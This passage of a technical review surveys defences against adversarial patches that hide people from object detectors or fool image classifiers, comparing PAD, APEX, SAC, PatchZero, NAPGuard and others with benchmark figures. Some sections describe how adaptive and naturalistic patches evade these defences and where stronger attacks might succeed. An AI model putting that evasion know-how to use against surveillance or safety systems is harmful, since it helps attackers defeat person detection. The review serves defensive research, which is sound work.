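I(A; B) = Σᵤ Σᵥ p(u, v) log( p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) )

Here p(u) is the share of pixels in window A with value u, and p(v) is the share in window B with value v. p(u, v) is the share of positions where A has value u and B has value v. Suppose half of the pixels in each window are dark and half are light. If dark pixels always line up with dark ones, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they line up at random, it is 0. PAD averages the mutual information between each window and its neighbours above, below, left and right, and flags low averages as suspicious. The calculation uses only pixel values, so the word "semantic" overstates what it measures.

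Spatial heterogeneity means that the patch has a different image quality from the rest of the picture. PAD detects this difference by resaving the picture as a JPEG at several quality levels and measuring how much each area changes. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and an area changes least when the new quality level is close to the one it already has. If the patch and the photograph come from files of different quality, they change by different amounts.

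PAD gives the two heat maps equal weight and keeps the highest 20% of the values in every picture, whether or not it contains a patch. It then removes small isolated areas to avoid damaging clean pictures. A general-purpose segmentation model, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), divides the picture into objects and regions, and PAD blacks out every region that lies mostly within the remaining suspicious area. Jing and colleagues list clean-picture results for three detectors, and PAD changed AP by less than half a point on each.

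The table shows person AP on YOLOv5 with INRIA pictures, averaged over the patches of each type.

| Defence | Noise patches | Printable patches | Naturalistic patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 38.4 | 34.8 |
| LGS | 91.5 | 48.9 | 43.2 |
| Jedi | 89.2 | 46.2 | 50.0 |
| PAD | 93.5 | 84.1 | 62.9 |

All three defences handle noise well, and PAD is clearly the best on printable patches, but digital tests may overstate its performance. When Jing and colleagues used one property at a time on another detector, YOLOv8, image quality alone gave an average AP of 84.0 over five patches and mutual information alone gave 78.6. Using both gave only 84.4. The patch and the scene differ in image quality because the researchers pasted one file into another. A camera records a printed patch and the scene together, and Jing and colleagues expect mutual information to work better in that case.

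Even so, PAD reduced the attack success rate of the printed patches in APRICOT to 2.27%, about as well as a segmentation network trained on APRICOT's own patches. Jedi also lowered the success rate there but failed to locate the patches, so a lower rate does not prove that a defence found them. Jing and colleagues attribute Jedi's effect to its autoencoder, which requires a resized picture.

Zheng and colleagues compared defences on a common benchmark and found that PAD was the only patch-locating defence largely unaffected by adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence.

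### Small patches in large pictures

PAD often missed the patches on distant pedestrians, which can be just a few pixels wide. In *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, Wang, Ni and colleagues call this problem signal dilution, because statistics computed over a whole picture can hide an anomaly in a small part of it. The anomaly is even weaker when the patch has an irregular outline or resembles the background.

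APEX, published in 2026, deals with dilution by analysing the picture in pieces. A 32-by-32-pixel patch takes up about 0.05% of a 1,920-by-1,080 picture, but about 5% of a 100-by-200 crop around the person wearing it. APEX uses the object detector to choose the crops. A detector normally reports a box only if its confidence is at least about 0.5. A hiding attack rarely pushes the confidence below 0.1, so APEX crops the picture around every box above 0.1.

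This step can miss people. At a threshold of 0.1, YOLOv3 found 97% of the labelled people in INRIA but only 81% of those in COCO. A patch on a person it missed would go undetected unless it fell inside another crop.

APEX makes two heat maps of each crop. For the blur map, it first blurs the crop, which weakens natural texture more than it weakens the blocks of colour in a patch. It then computes the mutual information between neighbouring areas, as PAD does. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either area, so two pieces of blank wall have little of it and may look unrelated. APEX therefore weights the map by the local entropy, which can raise a value by up to half.

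The boundary map shows where edges change abruptly in strength or direction. APEX computes it at full, half and quarter size and combines the results. This is meant to catch a patch whose colours match the background but whose outline does not.

APEX averages the two maps and keeps the highest 15% of values. It then uses SAM much as PAD does, accepting a region if more than 70% of it lies in the suspicious area. Finally, a model called LaMa fills in the region and a narrow margin around it. None of this requires training on patches, although Wang and colleagues chose four of the settings by trying 625 combinations.

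The table shows the percentage of digital patches that each method located with an IoU above 0.5, averaged over the attacks of each type. The infrared patches target thermal cameras.

| Patch type | Jedi | PAD | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not naturalistic | 41.9 | 64.9 | 78.5 |
| Naturalistic | 6.3 | 45.3 | 67.2 |
| Infrared | 23.4 | 48.0 | 68.5 |

Jedi's results vary a lot with who tests it. It located 93% of Thys and colleagues' patches in its developers' indoor test, 48% in Wang and colleagues' test, and 29% to 35% in Jing and colleagues' test, even though that last test used a more lenient measure. This may be partly because Jedi needs entropy statistics from pictures like those it will check, and Jing and colleagues found that its default settings worked poorly on their pictures. Outsiders have tested APEX and PAD less, so the figures for those two methods may also fall with more testing.

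Wang and colleagues switched off one part of APEX at a time. Against Thys and colleagues' patch, the full system located 82.42% of patches, compared with 75.66% without the crops and 61.90% without the blur map. Cropping therefore helps, but it is not the main reason APEX works on ordinary test pictures. Removing the boundary map raised the share located to 93.72%, but it also raised false positives from 5.63% to 23.97%. A false positive here means that APEX marked too large an area outside the patch in an attacked picture, so these rates do not measure how often APEX would damage a clean picture.

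APEX still mistakes some harmless busy textures for patches. On 1,529 paintings with digital patches, it reduced attack success from 71.52% to 17.65%, but its false positive rate was 27.52%. It often marked the faces in cubist pictures as patches. It can also fail in very dark scenes, or if the patch is shaped like a person.

### APEX on camera and under attack

For a physical test, Wang and colleagues printed one of Thys and colleagues' patches at 28 cm square and filmed volunteers wearing it. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against two of the five detectors they used.

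| Detector and distance | No defence | LGS | PAD | Jedi | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, 1 m | 29.71 | 16.68 | 6.54 | 4.71 | 3.74 |
| YOLOv3, 3 m | 23.38 | 15.43 | 11.22 | 2.08 | 1.86 |
| Faster R-CNN, 1 m | 23.67 | 15.27 | 11.18 | 2.89 | 2.34 |
| Faster R-CNN, 3 m | 19.29 | 11.39 | 8.33 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

APEX's large lead over Jedi in the digital tests almost disappears here. PAD did worse than Jedi because it blacked out parts of people's bodies. The test is also easy, because it uses a single patch design from 2019 that failed more than 70% of the time with no defence.

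Lighting made little difference. At 3 metres with YOLOv3, the attack success rate with APEX in place ranged from 1.86% in a hallway to 3.98% on a balcony. Most tests used plain white shirts. With black, striped and checked clothes, the rates were 3.95%, 6.28% and 6.97%, so patterned clothes probably help the attacker a little.

APEX takes 7 to 9 seconds per picture on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues reduced the average to 1.21 seconds by processing pictures in parallel on eight processors. This helps with a backlog of recorded video, but each picture still takes 7 to 9 seconds, which is far too slow for a moving car.

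They also tried three adaptive attacks, each adding a term to Thys and colleagues' loss function. The first penalised the number of boxes the detector reports, to leave APEX with nothing to crop. The second made the patch's average colour and contrast match those of its surroundings after blurring, and the third combined the two. The attacks shrank the highlighted areas on the heat maps, but APEX still found the patches and restored AP to slightly below its usual level. Wang and colleagues call this partial robustness.

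A stronger attack seems possible. The first penalty, as written, gives the optimiser little guidance, because a count of boxes does not change when one box's confidence falls slightly. The second matches only the mean and standard deviation of each colour, which a patch can do while having no mutual information with the wall behind it. None of the three includes a term for the boundary map. Wang and colleagues point out that the adaptive attacks take more computing time, up to 50 seconds per training round compared with 18 for the original. Over 500 rounds, that is about seven hours instead of two and a half, which would hardly deter a determined attacker.

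## Training a detector to recognise patches

Researchers chose entropy, edges and mutual information by hand, and a test based on one of these properties misses patches that lack it. A defender can instead collect pictures with patches in known places and train a second network to mark those places, so that it learns from examples what patches look like. The system then raises an alarm or covers the marked area.

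*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* is an early example, aimed at faint noise spread over the whole picture. The researchers put a small network, the rectifier, in front of an unchanged classifier. They trained the rectifier to alter noisy pictures so that the classifier gave the same answers as on the clean ones. A separate detector examined the frequencies in what the rectifier had removed and decided whether the picture was an attack. The defence succeeded up to 97.5% of the time on new pictures with new noise patterns.

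Computing more than about 100 noise patterns took too long, so the researchers made extra ones by taking small random steps in the directions of the real ones. This adds examples but probably not much variety. Defenders who train on patches have the same problem.

### The patch as one more object

The simplest way to find patches is to treat them as objects. In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) added a "patch" class to the object detector YOLOv2 to make Ad-YOLO. The new class adds one number to the 25 that YOLOv2 outputs for each box with the 20 classes of Pascal VOC. Ad-YOLO doesn't mask the patches it finds. Because YOLOv2 can already detect overlapping objects, Ad-YOLO can detect both a person and the patch on that person's chest, with almost no extra computation.

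To make training patches, the team attacked YOLOv2 with Thys and colleagues' method, retrained it on the resulting patches, and repeated the process until they had four versions of the model. They attacked each version five times from different starting pixels and saved ten patches at regular intervals during each attack. They used 160 of the resulting 200 patches for training. They pasted these onto INRIA's pedestrian photographs, added ordinary pictures, and trained with YOLOv2's usual loss, extended to cover the new patch class.

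Ad-YOLO's average precision (AP) for detecting people was 86.91 on clean INRIA pictures, compared with 88.13 for YOLOv2. On new pictures with patches added, Ad-YOLO's AP was 78.70 for patches from its training set and 77.82 for 40 other patches. When Ji and colleagues made new patches against each detector, YOLOv2's AP fell to 33.93, while Ad-YOLO's fell only to 80.31. Retraining YOLOv2 on patched pictures without the extra class for patches gave an AP of 61.65 at best.

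The small gap in Ad-YOLO's performance between familiar and new patches is weak evidence that it generalises. All 200 patches came from 20 runs of one attack method, and the paper does not say whether the 40 test patches came from separate runs, so some may be earlier or later versions of patches in the training set.

The attack on Ad-YOLO may also have been weaker than it looks. It used the same loss as the attack on YOLOv2, which lowers the highest objectness score in the picture. On Ad-YOLO, that score may belong to the patch itself, so the attack would have to hide the patch as well as the person. If nobody acts on reports of patches, an attacker could ignore the patch's score and try to hide only the person.

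Ad-YOLO fails against patches that make a detector report a person who is not there. Zheng and colleagues measured the AP of these false detections, so lower is better for the defender. On YOLOv2, the AP was 35.43 without a defence and 35.13 with Ad-YOLO, which labelled the patch "person".

*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses an object detector, but one with all the ordinary classes removed, leaving only "patch". This detector can run in front of any model, and in the same test it lowered the false-person score from 35.43 to 1.04. The team designed it for naturalistic patches, assuming that the harmful part of a patch is mostly in its fine detail. In their analysis, naturalistic patches are harder to find because their fine detail resembles the surroundings more closely than the fine detail of other patches does.

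They therefore trained the detector on a sharpened copy of each picture as well as the original:

G(x) = x − ∇²x

loss = (1 − α) L(x) + α L(G(x)) + β‖F(x) − F(G(x))‖²

Here ∇² is the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. Subtracting it exaggerates fine detail everywhere, which makes the patch and its surroundings more alike. L is the usual loss for finding the patch, and F(x) denotes the features the network computes from picture x. The last term penalises differences between the features of the two copies, and α and β are weights.

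During detection, NAPGuard also blurs the areas with the strongest coarse content, such as broad regions of light and colour, to make the remaining fine detail stand out. Wu and colleagues report that NAPGuard improved AP@0.5 for finding naturalistic patches by 60.24% on average over earlier methods. They presumably mean percentage points, since LGS, for example, scored only 4 to 6 on these patches.

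### Marking the patch pixel by pixel

An object detector draws a rectangle around a patch, while a segmentation network decides for each pixel whether it belongs to one. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained such a network for a defence called SAC. They made about 55,000 attacked pictures by optimising a 100-by-100-pixel patch against the object detector Faster R-CNN for each picture and position. These patches are input-specific. The network learned to minimise

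L = −Σ [ M log M̂ + (1 − M) log(1 − M̂) ]

where the sum runs over all pixels. M is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, and M̂ is the network's estimated probability that the pixel belongs to a patch.

The resulting mask often has holes, especially if the attacker has targeted the segmentation network. SAC repairs it by assuming that the patch is a square of one of a few sizes. It compares the mask with every possible square of side s and accepts a square if

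(number of pixels where the mask and the square disagree) / s² ≤ γ

SAC then blacks out every accepted square. Suppose the network marks 8,000 of the 10,000 pixels in a patch and 500 pixels outside it. The mask and the true square differ on 2,500 pixels, so the ratio is 2,500/10,000, or 0.25. With γ at 0.37, SAC accepts the true square and covers the whole patch.

This guarantees full coverage if the patch is a square of a listed size and the network's error is no more than γ. However, SAC starts with γ at 0.1 and raises it only until some square passes. If the error is above 10%, a wrong square might pass before the true one, so the guarantee no longer holds.

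*PatchZero*, by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, also trained a segmentation network, using equal numbers of attacked and clean pictures. It makes no assumption about the patch's shape. It enlarges the mask by a few pixels to catch the patch's border, then fills the masked area with the dataset's average colour. On one graphics processor, the whole system classified ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures in 12 minutes, or about 14 milliseconds each, compared with 8 minutes for the classifier alone. SentiNet and APEX take far longer per picture.

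Trained patch detectors also do little harm to object detection on clean pictures. Zheng and colleagues found an average person AP of 92.70 on clean pictures across 11 undefended object detectors. SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard each changed that average by at most 0.02 points, while PAD lowered it to 91.41 and Jedi to 87.86.

Covering a patch can cause errors even when the mask is right. If the patch lies on top of the object, the object stays hidden. In one of Liu and colleagues' pictures, the object detector reported SAC's black square as a television. They suggest retraining the object detector on pictures with random black blocks.

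### Training against attacks on the detector

A trained patch detector is itself a neural network, so an attacker can optimise a patch to fool it along with the original model. SAC's segmentation network gave little protection against this at first. Liu and colleagues therefore trained it further on patches made to fool it:

minimise over θ: λ L(clean picture) + (1 − λ) L(picture with the patch that maximises L)

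θ stands for the segmentation network's weights and L is the loss above. With λ at 0.3, the attacked pictures get most of the weight in the loss. Each training step makes new patches against the network's current weights. The patches only have to fool the segmentation network, so the defender needs neither the object detector nor any labelled objects. The defender also knows the correct mask, having chosen the patch's position.

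The table shows AP@0.5, averaged over object classes, under adaptive attacks with patches of 100 by 100 pixels. The xView images were taken from overhead.

| Defence | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Segmentation network trained on fixed examples | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| Plus training against its own attacks | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| Plus completion of the shape | 44.0 | 22.1 |
| Clean pictures, for comparison | 49.0 | 27.2 |

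The extra training accounts for most of the protection on COCO but much less on xView, where completing the shape helped more.

Xu and colleagues trained PatchZero in two stages. They first used patches that attacked only the classifier or object detector, because an untrained patch detector's gradients are almost random and attacking it would produce poor training examples. Once the patch detector had begun to work, they switched to patches that attacked both networks, and they generated new ones at every training step.

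The threshold that turns probabilities into a mask hinders small-step attacks that target both networks, much as SpaNN's thresholds do. Xu and colleagues kept the real threshold when running the system but replaced it with a smooth curve when calculating how to change the patch. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly on ImageNet and the AP@0.5 on Pascal VOC. The two ImageNet attacks differ in how they choose the size of each step.

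| Test | No defence | PatchZero, ordinary attack | PatchZero, adaptive attack | Perfect mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, fixed steps | 14.35 | 75.60 | 55.46 | 81.42 |
| ImageNet, self-tuning steps | 9.40 | 76.80 | 70.02 | 81.34 |
| Pascal VOC | 10.9 | 66.1 | 60.0 | 68.8 |

The "perfect mask" column shows what the system would achieve if it always found exactly the right pixels. Even after training against adaptive attacks, PatchZero lost another 26 points on ImageNet to patches made with fixed steps. Missing a few pixels may be enough to lower accuracy. On a collection of satellite images, the patch detector found 99.8% of patch pixels under an ordinary attack and 98.8% under an adaptive one, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 76.4%. The 1.2% missed under the adaptive attack is about 70 pixels per patch. PatchZero can also miss a patch completely if its texture resembles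 the background.

SAC lost only one point on COCO when the attack became adaptive, but this may be partly because the attack was weaker than it could have been. Liu and colleagues got past the threshold by calculating changes as if the threshold were not there, which Xu and colleagues believe is less effective than using the smooth curve. Liu and colleagues did try two more elaborate attacks, but both usually did less damage.

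Training of this kind therefore makes a detector much harder to fool with the attack used in training. The tests give weaker evidence about other attacks, because both teams trained and tested with closely related methods that adjust the patch in small steps. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, PAD, which needs no training, resisted adaptive attacks better than any of the trained detectors.

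### Few patches in many pictures

Collecting photographs of printed patches takes a lot of work, because someone has to print each patch and photograph it in real scenes. APRICOT contains 1,011 photographs but only 60 different patches, which were optimised to make three object detectors falsely report ten kinds of object. APRICOT originally marked each patch with a rectangle, and Liu and colleagues added exact outlines to train SAC on it.

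They trained and tuned SAC on photographs of 54 of the patches and tested it on 138 photographs of the other six. The attack success rate fell from 7.97% (11 photographs) without a defence to 2.17% (three photographs) with SAC. The patches rarely fooled this object detector even without a defence, so the test can't show much. Six patches are also too few to estimate how many others would escape detection. Even a detector that found all six could miss up to 39% of similar patches (95% confidence bound).

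GAP, which Wu and colleagues built for NAPGuard, contains 9,266 pictures but only 25 patches. Fifteen of the patches are naturalistic, and nine of those came from a single method. The team pasted the patches digitally onto INRIA and COCO pictures and used 5,617 of the results for training. Each patch appears in about 370 pictures on average, at different sizes and against different backgrounds. A detector trained on these pictures learns to recognise those patches reliably but learns little about what the next attacker's patch will look like.

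The training loss makes this worse. It rewards the network for marking the right pixels, whatever feature it uses to find them. A patch is adversarial because of its effect on another model, but the loss includes neither that model nor its output. If all the training patches have similar colours or a sharp rectangular border, the network can rely on those features alone. Training against attacks on the detector itself does not change this. Liu and colleagues describe the aim of their version of this training as finding any "patch-like" area.

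A defender could check what the network has learned by pasting in harmless pictures of the same size and shape as the patches. If the network marks these too, it has learned to find pasted rectangles, and it might do very well in digital tests but miss a printed sticker. PatchZero wrongly marked only about one pixel in 200,000 on clean pictures, but those pictures had nothing pasted into them, so this result doesn't show whether it would mark harmless pasted pictures.

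### Patches the detector has not seen

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) measured how much a detector's accuracy depends on having seen the patch before. They took ten patches from an earlier collection, all optimised against three classifiers, and pasted each one onto 2,000 ImageNet and 2,000 COCO pictures. They also used 2,000 clean pictures from each source. They trained each detector on clean pictures and pictures with one of the patches, then tested it on new pictures with the same patch or with each of the other nine.

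The detectors only determine whether a picture contains a patch, not where it is. A network trained for ordinary image recognition, either the convolutional VGG16 or a vision transformer, turns the picture into a list of features. A simple classifier then uses those features to label the picture as patched or not. The table shows accuracy with a linear classifier, averaged over the ten training patches.

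| Features from | COCO, same patch | COCO, other patches | ImageNet, same patch | ImageNet, other patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98% | 71% | 98% | 69% |
| Vision transformer | 97% | 80% | 97% | 77% |

VGG16 with AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak rules, had the highest accuracy on familiar patches, at about 99% on both sources. Kumar and Agarwal warn that such high accuracy can give a "false sense of security". AdaBoost was among the classifiers that lost the most accuracy on other patches.

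An accuracy of 70% is only 20 points better than guessing, which would score 50% on equal numbers of clean and patched pictures. The clean pictures are of the same kind in both tests, so the extra errors should nearly all be missed patches. If the tests were balanced, the VGG16 version missed roughly 60% of the unfamiliar patches on ImageNet, and the transformer version about 40%.

The choice of training patch made a large difference. With VGG16 features on ImageNet, a detector trained on one of the patches recognised it 99% of the time but scored only 57% on the others. With transformer features on COCO, the best training patch gave 86% on the others and the worst gave 73%. Adding noise absent from training, such as random bright and dark pixels, lowered accuracy on unfamiliar patches by another 5 or 6 points. Common ways of varying the training pictures, such as changing their colours or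 covering parts of them, made little difference.

Training on a single patch is a harsh test, since any real defender would use more. But the test is also lenient, because all ten patches come from one collection, whose maker used the same three classifiers for each. A patch made by a different method might be harder to recognise. Fine-tuning a whole network did not solve the problem either. A fine-tuned MobileNet-V2 did better than the transformer version on ImageNet but worse on COCO, and its accuracy varied more from patch to patch.

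Xu and colleagues found a smaller loss when they trained PatchZero on one attack and tested it on another, but the choice of training examples again mattered. When they trained it on the subtlest of three attacks, it kept the classifier's accuracy at about 81% against the other two. Accuracy against the subtlest attack was only 67% when they trained PatchZero on one of the more conspicuous ones. A defender with a limited budget should probably include hard-to-see patches in the training set.

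The variety of patches in the training data seems to matter more than their number. Zheng and colleagues tested SAC on a patch designed for clothing and made by a method absent from SAC's training data. SAC had trained on tens of thousands of different patches, but all came from the same kind of attack on one object detector. With SAC in place, person AP was only 4.17. Retraining SAC on GAP, which has at most 25 patches, raised AP to 63.19. Some of this gain may come from GAP's pictures, which resemble the test pictures more closely than SAC's original training data did.

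Retraining on poorly matched patches can also make a detector worse. NAPGuard, originally trained on GAP, had an AP of 52.21 on the same clothing patch, but only 43.85 after retraining on APRICOT. Retraining on APDE, Zheng and colleagues' own set of 94 patches, improved all three detectors they tried, though Ad-YOLO's AP was still only 22.36.

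## Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Many detection methods look for unusual visual features of optimised patches, such as high entropy, steep contrast or a texture that a trained network has learned to recognise. A naturalistic patch may have none of these. An attacker whose patch is a picture of a dog on a T-shirt could escape both the software and a guard, who would see only a dog. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Jedi, PAD and APEX all located fewer naturalistic patches than other digital patches.

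A patch that looks like a picture of a dog must still fool the model for the attack to work. Adversarial patches look odd because attackers optimise them for their effect on the model, so making one look ordinary may also make it weaker.

### Searching among natural pictures

*Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to restrict the search. A GAN is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture, and the other network learns to distinguish these pictures from real ones. After training, the generator turns most latent vectors into realistic pictures.

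Attackers usually adjust a patch's pixels directly. Hu and colleagues left the generator G unchanged and adjusted only the latent vector z:

P = G(z)

minimise over z: L_det(P) + 0.1 × L_tv(P)

P is the patch, and L_tv is the total variation term that Thys and colleagues also used. Lowering L_det hides people from the detector. To compute L_det, the attacker pastes P onto the people in each training picture, takes the highest product of objectness and "person" scores from any box, and averages these values over the pictures.

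The generator they mostly used turns 120 numbers into a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, which has 49,152 colour values. The attacker therefore searches only a tiny part of the space of possible patches. The generator also takes a class as input, and setting it to "dog" limits the search to pictures of dogs.

The search can still move z far from the values the generator was trained on, which tends to give unrealistic pictures. Those training values came from a standard normal distribution, so most entries were close to zero. Hu and colleagues clipped every entry to the range from −τ to τ. A higher τ allows a stronger attack but a less realistic picture. Their default of 50 is very loose, because a standard normal value is further than 4 from zero only about once in 16,000 draws. The generator itself probably did more than this limit to keep the dogs recognisable.

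They tested the patches on INRIA's pedestrian photographs, taking each detector's output on clean pictures as the ground truth, so AP without a patch is 100. A dog patch made for YOLOv2 lowered its AP to 12.06. A plain grey square lowered it only to 72.66, so most of the drop from the dog patch did not come from covering part of the person. Thys and colleagues' patch lowered AP further, to 2.13.

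Doan, Xue and colleagues did the same for classifiers, using flowers, in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*. They trained a GAN on 945 flower pictures from the web. They then started from a random latent vector and changed it in small steps towards flowers that made the classifier choose the target class. If none of the flowers fooled the classifier often enough, they tried another starting point. They also removed the background around each flower.

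Adversarial flowers made with 100 photographs worked on about 94% to 95% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, covering 10% to 20% of each picture. Ordinary flowers of similar size had much less effect, raising the classifier's error rate on 1,000 pictures from 21.1% to 30.5%, counting any wrong class as an error. One of the adversarial flowers had a success rate between about 92% and 97% in each of nine different positions.

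These flowers do not look like typical patches, but they still have a patch's effect on other images. The transplant test should therefore work on them, provided the saliency map finds them.

Doan and colleagues tested their flowers on two classifiers trained on attacked pictures. The classifiers were right on 80.43% and 72.2% of pictures with conventional patches, but on only 13.78% and 11.02% of pictures with flowers of the same size. Doan and colleagues suspect that the flowers exploit weaknesses that the training did not cover.

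### Patches from a diffusion model

Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from a text description. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. For training, its developers mix each picture x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √āₜ x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) ε

The number āₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t goes from 0 to 1,000, so x₁₀₀₀ is almost pure noise. A network learns to estimate the noise in xₜ, which makes it possible to start from noise and work back to a picture.

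The attacker first generates a picture from a prompt such as "A high quality photo of a Pomeranian, clean background". Each optimisation step then has four parts:

1. Add noise to the patch, up to about t = 500.
2. Remove the noise in three steps, guided by the same prompt.
3. Paste the result onto pedestrians and measure how well the detector still finds them.
4. Adjust the patch to lower that score.

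Removing the noise pulls the patch back towards a Pomeranian, so a harmful change survives best if it fits the picture of a dog. Lin and colleagues got results much like those from a GAN when they used too little noise, but when they used too much, the model drew a good dog unaffected by the attack.

The patch made for YOLOv2 lowered the detector's AP on INRIA from 100 on clean images to 11.62. For a physical test, the team printed a patch on T-shirts at 40 by 30 cm and filmed two people about two metres from the camera. AP fell to 23.33 indoors and 22.72 outdoors.

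They also tested the trained patch detector SAC. The table gives YOLOv2's AP.

| Patch | Without SAC | With SAC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' | 2.68 | 24.53 | 21.85 |
| Dog from a GAN | 12.06 | 16.32 | 4.26 |
| Picture from a diffusion model | 11.62 | 11.62 | 0.00 |

SAC gave no protection against the diffusion patch. Lin and colleagues attribute this to SAC's training on noise-like patches, but SAC was also weak against the conventional patch, recovering only about 22 of the 97 points lost. The result is evidence against SAC, but it is little evidence against defences that work differently.

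### How natural people find them

Lin and colleagues asked 114 people whether various patches looked natural. The share of votes saying yes was 2.63% for Thys and colleagues' patch, 14.03% for Hu and colleagues' patches and 69.29% for Lin and colleagues' own, while nearly everyone accepted the real pictures. Asked to choose between a GAN patch and a diffusion patch made for the same detector, about 81% of participants chose the diffusion patch. Hu and colleagues had reported from their own surveys that their patches looked much more natural than earlier ones. The two findings are compatible, since a patch may look better than noise and still not pass for a photograph.

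The flowers did even better. Doan and colleagues surveyed 250 people, who judged the flowers natural in 90.0% of votes, compared with 12.0% for Brown and colleagues' patches and 0.4% for Karmon and colleagues'. In a second survey of the same size, the adversarial flowers scored 89.6% and real photographs of flowers scored 97.2%.

In both cases, the patch's developers chose the examples and ran the survey. Voters also judged the pictures in isolation, and a flower that looks fine on a screen may look strange on a stop sign. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that flowers will not suit every scene.

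Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, found that the setting changes people's judgements. In a small test with 28 students, those who saw pictures alone preferred a flower, a bird and a cat, while those who had to imagine the pictures on a car preferred a cat, a dog and the cartoon character Pikachu. They also surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty claimed that their attack was natural or stealthy, but the survey lists a test with human participants for only five of those twenty.

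### What a natural look costs the attacker

A generator can make only a small subset of all possible patches, so at a given size, its strongest patch cannot be stronger than the strongest patch overall. Requiring a natural look therefore cannot strengthen the attack itself, though the loss of strength may be small.

With current methods, making a patch look like an ordinary picture often weakens it. Thys and colleagues' patch, which doesn't look natural, and one of Lin and colleagues' natural-looking patches were both made for YOLOv2. Across nine detectors, the first reduced average AP to 19.86 and the second to 41.18. *DAP* (Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to the limited latent space of GANs, which makes it hard to find a patch that is effective, inconspicuous and robust to changes in viewing conditions.

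The attacker can partly make up for this with a larger patch, but that gives the defender more pixels to find. Doan and colleagues' flower patches worked well only when they covered more than about 10% of the picture. When the team gave up the natural look and let the attack change the generator as well, patches covering 2% succeeded 98.1% of the time, averaged over 14 target classes.

In the largest study of the trade-off between naturalness and effectiveness, Li and colleagues had 126 people rate how natural a simulated car looked in 2,688 pictures, some with adversarial patterns. Each picture got 15 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Patterns that people found more natural generally fooled a classifier less often, although some viewing conditions made an attack both more natural and more effective.

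However, the attack strength lost by making a patch look natural is not fixed. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict people's ratings of naturalness and added its score to the objective of an existing attack. In a follow-up with 11 raters, the new patterns were rated about 19% more natural than the originals, and they were also slightly better at fooling the classifier. When Lin and colleagues stopped using text to guide the optimisation of a dog patch, it lost its natural look but became only slightly more effective, with AP on a small version of YOLOv4 falling from 8.45 to 8.21. Better image generators may reduce the loss in attack strength further.

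### Comparing eleven defences

Research teams had each tested their own patches or defences differently. Zheng and colleagues built a common benchmark, the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE), with 11 defences, 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors. Eight of the attack methods produced one patch for each detector, and the other five produced six more between them, for a total of 94 patches. Most of the patches hide people, but a few make a detector report a person who is not there. The researchers digitally pasted each patch into 1,000 pictures from INRIA and COCO, which produced 94,000 patched pictures.

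The table shows how nine of the defences did against hiding attacks. The lowest AP is the worst result for any combination of attack and detector.

| Defence | Mean person AP | Lowest person AP | AP on clean pictures | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 0.07 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | about 30 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 0.46 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 0.83 |
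| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 0.06 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 0.04 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3.4 |
| Z-Mask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 0.42 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12 |

NutNet, which flags regions that a network trained on clean pictures cannot reconstruct, ranks first, but its lead over PAD and NAPGuard is less than a point, too small to mean much. Its better worst-case result matters more, as does its speed, since PAD takes 30 seconds per picture. However, NutNet lowers AP on clean pictures by about three points. On one detector, YOLOv7, mean AP was also slightly lower with NutNet (63.66) than without it (65.14).

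Defences of the same general type had very different results. PAD and SAC both divide the picture into patch and background, but their results are 15 points apart. NutNet and DIFFender both rely on models that generate or reconstruct pictures, yet they are at opposite ends of the table.

Some of the entries differ from the systems their developers published. The original LGS darkens steep areas, but Zheng and colleagues considered this too weak against smooth patches and covered those areas instead. This may explain why LGS does better here than in Jing and colleagues' tests. DIFFender uses a diffusion model to find and repair patches. Its published code was incomplete, so the team rebuilt part of it, which may partly explain why DIFFender came last.

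Finding the right area mattered more than how a defence covered the patch. Filling the area with black worked better than filling it with grey, and repairing the picture helped only some defences. Larger patches were easier to locate, but AP after defence was lower for them. In the tests of that attack, PAD and NutNet removed every false person detection on all six detectors.

### Printed patches, adaptive attacks and guarantees

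For a physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 of the patches and took 540 frames with a phone, varying the light, the angle and the distance, up to 9 metres. The attacks weakened with distance, with AP rising from about 60 to 85, and in brighter light. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, which is the view an attacker would aim for. AP there was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

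Defences that did well in digital tests generally did well here too, except for PAD. It found the patches but also mistook people for patches and covered them, as it had in Wang and colleagues' physical test. With 540 frames for 30 patches, each patch appears only 18 times on average, which is too few to show much about any one patch in any one condition.

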